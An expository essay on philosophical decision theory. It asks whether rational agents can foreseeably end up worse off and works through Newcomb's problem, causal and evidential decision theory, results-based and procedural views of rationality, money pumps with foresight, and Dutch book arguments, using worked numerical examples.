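# Can rational agents predictably end up worse off?

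## Rational choice and the meaning of a predictable loss

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually an individual person, should choose given what the agent believes and wants. Philosophers, economists and statisticians all work on it, and they disagree about which rules of choice are rational. Many of these disputes involve the argument from predictable loss. According to this argument, a rule cannot be rational if anyone can see in advance that people who choose by it will end up worse off than they could have been. Philosophers have used it against people whose preferences run in a circle, people who revise their beliefs in unorthodox ways, and both of the leading theories of rational choice. How good the argument is depends on what "worse off", "could have been" and "see in advance" mean, and defining these phrases precisely requires some preliminary concepts.

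### A walk with or without an umbrella

A walker leaving the house wonders whether to take an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a version of this stock example. The things she can do are called acts, and the features of the world that she cannot control and is unsure about are called states. An act and a state together determine an outcome.

| | No rain | Rain |
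|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable walk (10) | miserable wet walk (0) |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable walk (6) | comfortable walk (6) |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much she wants each outcome. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed a way to give them a meaning. The best outcome gets a 10 and the worst gets a 0. A walk with the umbrella gets a 6 if she would find it exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so her 6 cannot be compared with anyone else's. This is one reason why so many of the puzzles use dollar amounts and ask the reader to suppose that the agent cares only about money.

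Her credence in a state is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by her credence in the state that would yield it. If her credence in rain is 0.5, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and taking it has 6. If her credence in rain drops to 0.3, the expected utility of leaving it rises to 7, and leaving it becomes the better act. The orthodox rule is to choose an act with the greatest expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions chooses as if following that rule. Their theorem gives no reason to meet the conditions. The best-known attempt to give one is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with circular preferences poorer and with nothing gained.

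An agent can make some choices without using credences. Suppose the walker also owns a torn umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance in dry weather (6) and worse than having no umbrella in the rain (−1), so leaving it at home is better in both states. One option dominates another if it does better in every state of the world and the choice does not affect which state occurs.

The proviso about what the choice affects is easy to overlook. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student ignores the effect of studying on whether she passes her exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she will have had more fun if she did not study, so not studying seems to dominate. Suppose the utilities are 5 for passing without study, 1 for passing with study, −2 for failing without study and −8 for failing with study. Suppose also that she is 90 per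 cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has one of −0.6.

When choices come one after another, theorists draw a decision tree, with a branch for each option and for each thing the agent might learn along the way. The walker again faces an even chance of rain, but now she can tell from the clouds halfway along whether it is coming, and can then turn back for a short dry walk worth 4. Backward induction solves the tree from the last choice to the first, assuming that the agent will choose rationally at each later point. She will go on if the sky is clear (10 against 4) and turn back if it is dark (4 against 0). Leaving the umbrella is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, which now makes it better than taking it.

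But suppose she knows that once she is walking she always presses on, even if it clouds over. Then leaving the umbrella is worth 5 again, and she should take the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this kind of planning, in which the agent considers the choices she expects to make later and ignores the ones she only wishes she would make. An awkward consequence is that "Leave the umbrella and turn back if it clouds over" is still the best plan anyone could write down for her, but it is unclear whether that plan is available to her.

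### Two ways to weigh what an act cannot change

The two leading theories of rational choice both assume the expected utility rule. They differ in how they treat facts that an act gives evidence about but does not influence. A coin toss can give evidence without influence in the same way. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does not affect how the next toss lands.

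Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in one notation. Let K be a full description of whatever the act does not influence, and let C describe what it does influence. Write u(A, K) for the expected utility of doing A if K is how things stand: the sum, over every C, of Pr(C given K and A) times the utility of the resulting outcome. Both theories calculate this part in the same way. They part at the next step, which averages over every possible K:

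Causal decision theory (CDT): value of A = Σ Pr(K) × u(A, K)

Evidential decision theory (EDT): value of A = Σ Pr(K given A) × u(A, K)

CDT and EDT differ only in how they weight each K. A follower of CDT uses her unconditional credence in K, while a follower of EDT uses her credence in K conditional on her doing A. Following CDT therefore means choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence, and following EDT means choosing the act whose performance would be the best news. The two rules agree about the walker because her taking an umbrella is no evidence about the weather. They also agree about the student because studying influences passing, which therefore falls under C.

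They diverge in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A highly reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise, it left that box empty. She knows all this and wants as much money as she can get.

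| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there and taking both boxes is strong evidence that it is not. A causal decision theorist takes both. The predictor has already acted, so nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so she concludes that two-boxing dominates.

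According to Schwarz's textbook, each camp accuses the other of something like the student's mistake. Evidential theorists think the student forgot that she was more likely to pass if she studied, and that two-boxers forget that the million is more likely given one-boxing. Causal theorists think she forgot that studying helps to bring about a pass, whereas the choice in Newcomb's problem does not help to bring about the million. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but because of a different case. They think one can come to find either weighting appealing, and that Newcomb's problem alone does not show the evidential one to be irrational.

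### The argument and three ways to resist it

In some tragedies only the audience can see the disaster coming. In others the protagonist sees it too and walks into it all the same. Hedden (2015), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, borrows the second kind as a model for beliefs and desires that lead people, step by step, to their own "acknowledged, predictable disadvantage". Philosophers, he observes, have often condemned such attitudes as irrational simply because they lead there. Written out, the reasoning is this:

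1. Theory T permits or requires a pattern of choice X.
2. Those who follow X are foreseeably worse off than they would be with an available alternative Y.
3. No rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative.
4. So T is false.

The pattern can be a single choice or a long series of choices. The argument is valid. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that X is not rational, so a theory of rational choice that permits X is mistaken. The closest published argument concerns Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes it from Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, a defence of the evidential side. Ahmed and Price argue that one-boxers earn more on average and that everyone can see this, so anyone who follows CDT takes the foreseeably worse option. They conclude that one-boxing is the rational choice. To get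 from "foreseeably worse" to "irrational" they need something like premise 3, and Weatherson rejects that step. He points out that for almost any two theories, someone can construct a case in which the first earns more on average than the second, and often another in which it earns less. If premise 3 is about average returns, it could rule out almost every theory, including the one it was meant to support.

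Both sides usually accept premise 1, although Weatherson counts four families of causal theory that agree about Newcomb's problem and disagree elsewhere, so followers of one may suffer a loss that followers of the others avoid. If premise 1 is granted, a defender of T has three possible replies.

She can say that the loss is not foreseeable in the sense that matters. If the walker leaves her umbrella and gets soaked, a neighbour who had checked the weather radar may well have foreseen it, but nobody would call the walker irrational, because she had not seen the radar. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, therefore counts only what an agent could foresee from her own evidence at the time of choice.

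Or she can say that Y was never available. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, imagines a host who lets known supporters of CDT order anything from a five-star menu and offers known supporters of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence against EDT, since nobody in the second group could have ordered from the menu. The walker who never turns back is a harder case. She is physically able to walk home but will later choose not to, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes an option unavailable or merely unlikely.

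The remaining reply is to deny premise 3 and hold that rational people sometimes do foreseeably worse. A comparison with belief makes this more plausible. An inflated opinion of one's talents may well keep a person cheerful and productive, but it does not follow that an accurate opinion is irrational. Whether the same is true of choices is an open question.

### Four things "predictably worse off" can mean

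The meaning of premise 2 depends on the kind of loss involved. The strongest kind is a sure loss, a result worse than an available alternative however the world turns out. The philosopher Ryan Doody describes someone who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple and then another nickel to trade back. The trader ends up with the same banana and ten cents less, which is worse than not trading, whatever else happens. But even a sure loss may not be predictable. If the trader wanted the apple at noon and had lost the taste for apples by one o'clock, perhaps nobody at noon could have foreseen the second trade. The loss would then be due to bad luck or fickleness. Premise 2 requires that somebody, preferably the trader, could have foreseen the whole series of trades before it began.

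Whether a loss is sure also depends on what counts as a state. Causal theorists treat the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem as the state, and on that view the one-boxer passes up $1,000 whatever the box holds. Schwarz makes this charge. Each side can therefore accuse the other of a predictable loss, but they mean different things by "predictable loss".

An expected loss is weaker, since it requires only that a choice do worse on average, weighted by probability, than an available alternative. With even odds of rain and no chance to turn back, leaving the umbrella is an expected loss of one unit (5 against 6), though the walker who leaves it comes out ahead half the time. Whether a choice is an expected loss depends on whose probabilities are used. If they are the agent's own at the moment of choice, an agent who maximises expected utility can never take an expected loss in a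 single choice, because the rule forbids it. To show that she takes one, a critic has to use someone else's probabilities, her own at an earlier time, a whole series of choices, or a different way of weighting. In Newcomb's problem the critic uses a different weighting. Two-boxing is an expected loss if the contents of the box are weighted by Pr(K given A), but an expected gain of $1,000 if they are weighted by Pr(K). Schwarz objects that a critic who uses the first weighting to show that two-boxers foreseeably do worse has assumed EDT.

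Repetition can turn an expected loss into a near-certain one. Suppose the walker goes out every day with even odds of rain, each day's weather independent of the last, and compare never carrying the umbrella with always carrying it. The chance that never carrying it has left her better off is 50 per cent after one walk, about 17 per cent after ten, under 2 per cent after a hundred, and negligible after a thousand. She can work this out on the first morning from her own credences, and she could follow the other policy through the same weather, so her choice seems hard to defend. But the calculation depends on repetition. Someone who faces a choice once, such as whether to have a dangerous operation, has no long run over which the results can average out, so repetition can't make her expected loss near-certain.

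Earning less on average than other people is different again, because it doesn't compare the agent's earnings with what she could have earned by choosing differently. People who never carry umbrellas probably live mostly in dry places, and their walks go better on average than those of people who always carry one. Anyone with the statistics can foresee that this will continue, but that gives someone in a wet town no reason to leave the umbrella at home. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer apply this point to money and conclude that rational choice goes with the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they have. A fair comparison has to match people who faced the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what makes choices the same. Ahmed and Price, answering a case in which followers of EDT appear to earn less, object that its author has averaged over the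 wrong population of acts. Schwarz would compare only agents for whom everything outside their control was the same, including the contents of the opaque box, and he admits that he cannot justify this to someone who does not already share his view.

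## Whether rationality is judged by results or by procedure

Premise 3 of the argument from predictable loss is that no rational pattern of choice is foreseeably worse than an available alternative. Its plausibility depends on what makes a choice rational. On the results view, a way of choosing is rational if and only if it tends to get people at least as much of what they want as any other way open to them. On the procedural view, a choice is rational if and only if it responds correctly to the agent's beliefs, aims and reasons at the time.

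People on both sides usually take the agent's ends as given. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, does this in describing instrumental rationality as taking the best means to the ends one desires. But theorists who agree on this can still disagree about what counts as success. Most decision theorists measure it by the agent's preferences among whole outcomes. Thoma measures it by more basic desires for features of those outcomes, partly because a preference can shift briefly and misrepresent what the person wants. For example, a guest who means to drink little may, late in the evening, prefer another glass. If she has it, she succeeds by her preference at that moment but may fail by her lasting desire for a clear head.

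### Single outcomes and general tendencies

A man bets his life savings on one number at roulette and wins. A surgeon operates on a patient who will die without the operation, which saves 95 patients in 100, and the patient dies. Hardly anyone would call the bet rational or the operation irrational, because the man would have lost everything on 36 spins out of 37 and the surgeon chose the patient's best chance. Defenders of the results view can agree, because they judge a way of choosing by the results it tends to produce.

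An experiment that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon liked to cite shows the difference between an outcome and a tendency. Subjects see a random sequence of two symbols, 70 per cent X and 30 per cent O, and earn a reward each time they correctly guess the next symbol. Always guessing X would be right 70 per cent of the time, but almost nobody does this. Most people look for a pattern, end up guessing X about 70 per cent of the time, and are right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). On a single symbol, the pattern-seeker does better than someone who always guesses X 9 per cent of the time and worse 21 per cent of the time, so one guess is little evidence of which method is better. Over a hundred symbols, the person who always guesses X comes out ahead in about 98 per cent of runs.

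Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, also gave the two conceptions roughly their present names, but he used the words in his own sense. He calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals, given the conditions and constraints. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and requirements determine the answer, so if a shopper chose that diet by accident, the behaviour would still be substantively rational. Simon calls behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

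Simon thought economists had studied what people choose and neglected how they decide. Many problems have a best answer that would take too long to find by checking every option. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 quadrillion routes to compare, so he needs a method that finds a good route in reasonable time. Expert chess players face the same difficulty. They examine fewer than about a hundred continuations and stop when a move looks good enough.

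Simon's use of the word "procedural" can mislead here. He recommends the salesman's shortcut because it finds good routes with a manageable amount of computation, so he is judging a method of thinking by its results. Philosophers who hold the procedural view think a choice can be a correct response to the agent's reasons even if people who respond that way tend to do badly.

### Success-first decision theory and "winning"

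In *Success-First Decision Theories*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) develops a results view in detail, comparing the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug. A drug trial varies the treatment, controls for everything else and records who recovers. Greene's trials do the same with ways of choosing, controlling for luck, false beliefs and differences in ability, and recording how well people do. They are thought experiments, since the description of a problem such as Newcomb's already settles who gets what. Greene looks first for the way of choosing that succeeds and then works back to the axioms, whereas orthodox theorists start from axioms that seem compelling and accept whatever follows from them.

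The inspiration is a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Matching on heads is as good as matching on tails, so standard game theory gives no reason to favour either, and two people who choose at random will match half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads". If nine people in ten do so, a random pair will match 82 per cent of the time. Schelling concluded that players should use whichever rule works best, "whatever its rationalization".

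I don't think this is a problem for the procedural view, since someone who expects her partner to say "heads" has an excellent reason to say it too.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, imagines a gambler who asks why he should care about maximising expected utility. Greene finds it strange to reply that it would be incoherent not to, or that the axioms are intuitive. The natural answer is that people who bet this way tend to win more. Niko Kolodny, who treats rationality as a matter of coherent reasoning, has concluded that there may be no good answer to "why be rational?". Greene takes this conclusion as a reason to reject the account of rationality behind it.

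Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar point more bluntly. In *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, Yudkowsky (2009) recalls coining the phrase "rationalists should win" in response to people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and then complain that the predictor rewards unreasonable people. He argues that if supposedly irrational agents outdo someone on a "systematic and predictable basis", that person should reconsider what is rational.

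The slogan has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, losing is evidence of irrationality, as when Yudkowsky in 2023 called a person's current winnings a "sanity check" on how rational that person can claim to be. A defender of the procedural view can accept this. A doctor whose patients keep dying should suspect her methods, even if good medicine isn't the same thing as a high survival rate. But to show that two-boxing is irrational, Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that any way of choosing that predictably loses is irrational. A later essay on the forum, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, calls the shortened slogan "a bit of a trap", but agrees with its original criticism of people who perform rituals of logic that get in the way of their goals.

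One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised the case of a being who offers a million dollars to people if and only if they are irrational. If rationality is whatever wins, then being irrational is rational. Greene excludes such cases from the trials because a fair trial may reward people for their actual or predicted choices, but not for the theory they use to choose. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, their deaths don't count against the theory, just as a flu drug isn't discredited if someone poisons all the patients who took it.

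### Acts, rules and dispositions

Defenders of a results view must say whose probabilities they use to calculate expected results. Greene imagines a situation in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and works out how well each way of choosing does there on average. Suppose one of the subjects guessing symbols is convinced that the sequence has a pattern. By the experimenter's probabilities, she is taking an expected loss. In the situation Greene imagines, the pattern is real and her guesses do as well as she expects, so the fault lies in her belief and not in how she acts on it. Greene calls this standard conditional reliability. Valid reasoning is also conditionally reliable, since it leads to true conclusions if the premises are true.

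If the results view judges single acts by their expected results, then the rational act is the one with the greatest expected utility, given the agent's own probabilities and utilities. Most decision theorists who hold the procedural view would recommend the same act, so the two views are close on single acts. The serious disagreements begin when someone assesses a rule or a disposition instead.

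Suppose a woman would pay up to $60 for a rug. If sellers know that she walks away from any price above $50, they ask for $50 and she gains $10. If they know that she will take any price below $60, they ask for $58 and she gains $2. One day a careless seller asks her for $55 and won't bargain. Buying is the better act, because it gains her $5 and walking away gains her nothing, but walking away follows from the better disposition. The philosopher David Gauthier would once have called walking away rational. In 1986 he proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is rational.

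A rule specifies what to do, and a person can follow it once without being inclined to follow it again, whereas a disposition is a lasting feature of the person that others may detect and respond to before she acts. Greene tests whole decision theories and counts the effects of adopting one. On this approach, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what the test should vary. If it varies the act and holds the contents of the box fixed, two-boxers gain an extra $1,000. If it varies the theory and lets the predictor respond, people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million.

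Greene favours testing theories by their results because bad luck, ignorance and weakness already keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if rationality were a further hindrance. A natural reply is that a person making a choice controls only what she does now. When the seller asks for $55, nothing she does will change what other sellers have already asked. Greene grants that most people see it this way when they imagine a particular decision in detail, but thinks their intuition reverses when they ask which decision procedure they would build into a robot whose program everyone could read. But even if an engineer has a reason to build a robot that walks away when asked for $55, it isn't obvious that the robot has the same reason to walk away.

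### Reliable beliefs and the evil demon

Philosophers have had a similar argument about belief. In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), this view, reliabilism, explains why perception and good reasoning justify beliefs and wishful thinking does not.

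Reliabilists must say which process they mean. When Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house, he is using perception, vision, and the visual recognition of maples in sunshine, and each may have a different rate of success. Anyone who assesses rules of choice has the same problem. The roulette player followed both the rule "put your savings on a number", which nearly always ends in ruin, and the rule "put your savings on the number that is about to come up", which never fails. If the rule is narrow enough, assessing it amounts to assessing the single outcome.

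Greene avoids choosing among narrow rules by assessing complete theories, which specify an act for every decision problem. But a critic can then change any theory's recommendation in one case where the change would improve the outcome. The revised theory does better in that case and equally well in all the others, so it is the better theory when judged by results, even if nobody can give a reason for the change. Greene accepts this and hopes that the best theory overall will look less contrived.

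A more famous objection to reliabilism is the new evil demon problem, which Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer published in 1983. In Graham's version, from *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is floating in a vat and a computer produces them. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, and she has no way to find out. Her perception is thoroughly unreliable, yet she seems to reason as well as Norma does. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz conclude that "reliability has nothing to do with epistemic justification".

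Some reliabilists reply that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified, but they usually grant that she is rational to hold them. Others say that her beliefs are justified because perception is reliable in normal circumstances. Graham sympathises with the second reply but thinks it needs more explanation, since a Scottish banknote can buy coffee in Glasgow but not in New Jersey. For the theory of choice, it matters more that both groups can accept that Vicki is rational.

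Suppose Vicki wants to feed hungry children, and each month she gives money to what looks like an excellent charity. She keeps receiving letters of thanks, but neither the charity nor its children exist. Whoever runs the computer would feed a real child each time she kept her money. She is able to keep it, and doing so would serve her aim better every month. She therefore fails systematically, and the computer's operator could predict every failure. But Vicki has no evidence of this, and it would be absurd to call her giving irrational.

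This is why premise 3 covers only foreseeable loss, and it supports Ahmed's view that only what the agent could foresee from her own evidence should count. If the operator grew careless and Vicki noticed that every letter described the same child, she would have some evidence that her gifts were failing, and at some point it would become irrational to ignore it. Yudkowsky's losers are in that position because they can see their own losses accumulate.

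### Accuracy and consistency

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds a different results view. He calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational to the extent that it fits the environment where people use it. One such rule, for guessing which of two cities is larger, is to check the best clue, such as whether a city has a top football team, and to try the next clue only if the first doesn't separate them. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have found that rules like this can predict new cases about as well as statistical methods that weigh all the clues. Looking for patterns, which cost Simon's subjects money, may likewise serve people well outside the laboratory, where many sequences do have patterns.

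Gigerenzer cares more about whether judgements are accurate than whether they are consistent with one another. Inconsistent judgements can be more accurate than consistent ones. In a town where it rains on 70 per cent of days, one forecaster always gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4. These are inconsistent because they add up to 1.1 rather than 1. Another always gives 0.1 and 0.9, which are consistent but badly wrong. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to take each probability's distance from the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what doesn't), square it and add the results. By this measure, the inconsistent forecaster's average error is 0.43 and the consistent one's is 1.14.

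The inconsistency does reduce accuracy. The forecaster who says 0.7 and 0.4 would have had an error 0.005 smaller with 0.65 and 0.35, whether or not it rained. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, on this measure, for every inconsistent set of probabilities there is a consistent set that is more accurate whatever happens. The inconsistent forecaster's loss is therefore certain but tiny. The consistent forecaster's loss is far larger but not certain, since he does very well on dry days. Someone who cares about results has more reason to worry about the consistent forecaster. How much inconsistency costs people in real markets is an empirical question.

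### What follows for premise 3

On the results view, premise 3 is close to true by definition, as long as it is about the same thing that the view judges by results. Greene judges decision theories this way, so for Greene a theory whose followers foreseeably do worse in a fair trial is not the right theory. But someone who judges acts by their results can reject premise 3 for patterns of choice. She can say that buying the rug for $55 is rational because it has the best results of any act available at the time, and admit that people who never pay more than $50 will foreseeably do better. Gigerenzer could accept premise 3 if "worse" means worse in the environments where people use a rule. A loss that arises only in a contrived series of trades would then count for little.

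On the procedural view, premise 3 needs an argument, which is easy to give for a single choice. If a person can see that an option will leave her worse off, by her own standards, than another she could take, she has a reason to avoid it, and if she chooses it anyway, she fails to respond to her reasons. A series of choices is harder because each one may be a correct response to her reasons at the time, even though she could have foreseen from the start that the whole series would leave her worse off. A defender of the procedural view must then either identify a mistaken choice in the series or accept that rational people can foreseeably end up worse off.

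## Money pumps and Dutch books: loss as proof of irrationality

A money-pump argument concludes that certain preferences are irrational because they can lead someone into a ruinous series of trades, even if each trade makes sense on its own. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. A university dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she gains prestige for only a little less money. But she prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters more to her than the title, so her preferences form a cycle.

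She starts with A. The dean offers to swap it for C, and she accepts because she prefers C. He then offers her B for C, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers to swap A for B if she pays $20. She prefers A to B by enough to pay this, so she accepts and ends up with A−, which is contract A less $20. The dean can now begin again. Her loss is certain, because chance plays no part, and voluntary, because she could have kept A for nothing. She could avoid the loss by never paying for a swap, but if she prefers A to B, there should be some sum, however small, that she would pay to have A instead.

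### Seeing the trades coming

Premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss covers only foreseeable losses, so a convincing money pump has to work on someone who knows the whole series of offers in advance and whose preferences stay the same throughout.

Knowing the offers doesn't help a naive chooser, who ignores her later choices. Gustafsson describes two ways she may do this. She may treat each offer as if it were the last, as the candidate did, or she may pick an attractive plan at the start without asking whether she will keep to it. For every contract there is another she prefers, so to pick a plan she needs a rule for choosing when her preferences form a circle. A plausible rule excludes only A−, because she prefers A to A− and to everything that A− beats. She may then plan to make two swaps and finish with B. But once she has B, she can no longer get A for free, and she prefers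 A− to B, so she pays.

A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction. She predicts that she would pay the $20 if she ever held B, so swapping C for B would leave her with A−. She prefers C to A−, so she would refuse that swap. She therefore accepts the dean's first offer, refuses the next one and ends up with C, having paid nothing. If she had preferred A− to C, she would have refused the first swap and also paid nothing.

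Many philosophers concluded that money pumps work only on people without foresight. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, recalls arguing this too, until he found a counterexample in autumn 1997. Suppose the dean makes one offer in each of exactly three rounds. If she refuses an offer, he repeats it in the next round. She will accept the last offer, since it gets her something she prefers and nothing follows it. She will also swap in the second round. If she holds C by then, swapping leads to A− and refusing leads to B, and she prefers A−. If she still holds A, swapping leads to B and refusing leads to C, and she prefers B. In the first round, then, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. She ends up trading A for A−, even though she foresaw this from the start.

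To work out where a refusal would lead in this pump, she has to make the strong assumption that she would choose rationally after refusing. But if backward induction is right, refusing is itself irrational, and someone who has just made one irrational choice has some reason to expect another. If she expects another, her predictions may change, and refusing may no longer look like a mistake.

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem by asking for the fee first. The candidate again starts with A and knows about all three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

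| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | A− | she gets offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | she gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A |

She would take C at offer 3, since she prefers it to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between A− and B, and she prefers A−. So she pays $20 to keep a contract she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

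Here we need only assume that she stays rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at points she can reach by rational choices; we need not assume anything about how she would behave after a mistake. Suppose that refusing offer 1 and refusing offer 2 were both rational. Then she would still be rational at offer 3 and would take C, and she would know this at offer 2. But she prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 would not have been rational after all. So if refusing offer 1 is rational, she will take B at offer 2. But she prefers A− to B, so refusing offer 1 isn't rational either.

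The loss can be large. If her preferences stay circular at any price, as long as each contract costs only a cent more than the one she prefers it to, a longer series of offers makes her start by paying $1,000,000.02 to keep A.

A defender of the candidate's preferences can still dispute premise 2 of the argument from predictable loss, which requires an available alternative. Nobody prevents the candidate from saying no three times, but at offer 1 she can't make her later self turn down C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is the best she can do at that point, and blames her preferences for putting her there. In Schwarz's restaurant, followers of EDT ate badly because the host wouldn't let them order from the menu, whereas the candidate misses out on the free contract only because of what she herself will prefer when the dean offers her C.

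Ahmed has proposed a rule that would protect her, which is to avoid any option that could lead, through permissible choices, to a result she would have excluded at the start. Paying the $20 leads to A−, so she refuses. Gustafsson objects that the reasoning above still shows that refusing is irrational. Ahmed replies that even so, she keeps her money. If Ahmed is right, people with cyclic preferences aren't bound to lose, and a critic can say only that they must choose irrationally to avoid losing.

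### Whether a resolute chooser escapes

A resolute chooser makes a plan and keeps to it. Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of this approach, thinks that people do better this way than by backward induction. A resolute candidate could plan to refuse all three offers, keeping A and paying nothing. But she would then have to turn down C at the last offer even though she prefers it to A, and it isn't clear how she could do that.

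The candidate may simply act against her preference and choose A over C. A dieter who refuses dessert also acts against a preference, but he can at least say that he preferred to skip dessert when he made his plan. The candidate can't say the same about choosing A, because she already preferred C when she made her plan. She also can't say that she turns C down to save $20, because by the last offer she keeps the $20 whichever contract she takes.

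McClennen himself answers that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that she wants A by the last offer. But then she no longer has the preferences that the money pump was meant to discredit. Gustafsson therefore counts defeating the pump this way as a success for the money-pump argument.

She could also bind herself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. If she can do this, the list of offers should include it as an extra option, which may have a price. In some situations, she still won't be able to bind herself, or doing so will cost more than the dean's fee.

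She may also care about not being a money pump. In the dean's original scheme, she might prefer B to paying for A, a contract she once had for nothing. Gustafsson calls this irrational because the chance to keep A for nothing is gone by then, and its loss is a sunk cost. But many people resent paying for what they used to have free, and it is hard to show that they are irrational rather than merely touchy. Gustafsson needs to restrict what people may rationally care about, and acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory.

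Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute chooser can escape a money pump if she finds at least one option acceptable when she sees them all together, because she can then plan to get it. With some circular preferences, she finds none acceptable, so she has no plan to keep to and being resolute doesn't help. Even where it does help, Rabinowicz regards resoluteness as a useful form of self-control that some people have more of than others, not as a requirement of rationality. A person who lacks it may therefore lose money without being irrational at any moment.

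### A Dutch book and two ways to read it

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone with inconsistent beliefs, as a money pump does to someone with inconsistent preferences. The forecaster in the previous section gave rain a credence of 0.7 and no rain a credence of 0.4. Suppose he will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a given outcome happens, at a price equal to his credence in that outcome. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on rain for $0.70 and a ticket on no rain for $0.40. He pays $1.10 in total, and exactly one ticket pays $1, so he loses $0.10 whether or not it rains.

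| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain, for 70 cents | +30 cents | −70 cents |
| Ticket on no rain, for 40 cents | −40 cents | +60 cents |
| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

Each ticket is worth exactly what he pays for it by his own credences, but together they cost him $1.10 and pay $1. If his credences had been 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from him for 90 cents and collected $1. The bookmaker makes 10 cents in both cases without needing to know anything about the weather.

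According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone can make a Dutch book against any set of credences that breaks the rules of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that nobody can do so against credences that obey the rules, provided the number of bets is finite.

The forecaster's prices don't guarantee that he will lose money, though a sure loss is the simplest account of what is wrong with them. He loses nothing if he declines to bet or never meets a clever bookmaker, and he should notice by adding his prices that he is paying $1.10 for a dollar. A foolish bookmaker might even buy both tickets from him at those prices, giving him a 10-cent gain whatever the weather. Alan Hájek, who calls this a "Czech book", restores the difference between losing and gaining by assuming that people take any bet they consider fair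 or better. Consistent people can then also make sure gains when prices are good, but only inconsistent people are open to sure losses.

Some sensible credences also expose people to a sure loss, which is a further difficulty for this account. Suppose a student has to post odds on a complicated statement of logic that is in fact true. If she has no idea whether it is true, a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. But if she sells a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the statement is true, she is certain to lose 50 cents. A credence of 1 would have been reckless, but it would have avoided this loss. She could not have foreseen the loss from her own evidence, so premise 2 doesn't hold for her, although she breaks the rules of probability just as the forecaster does.

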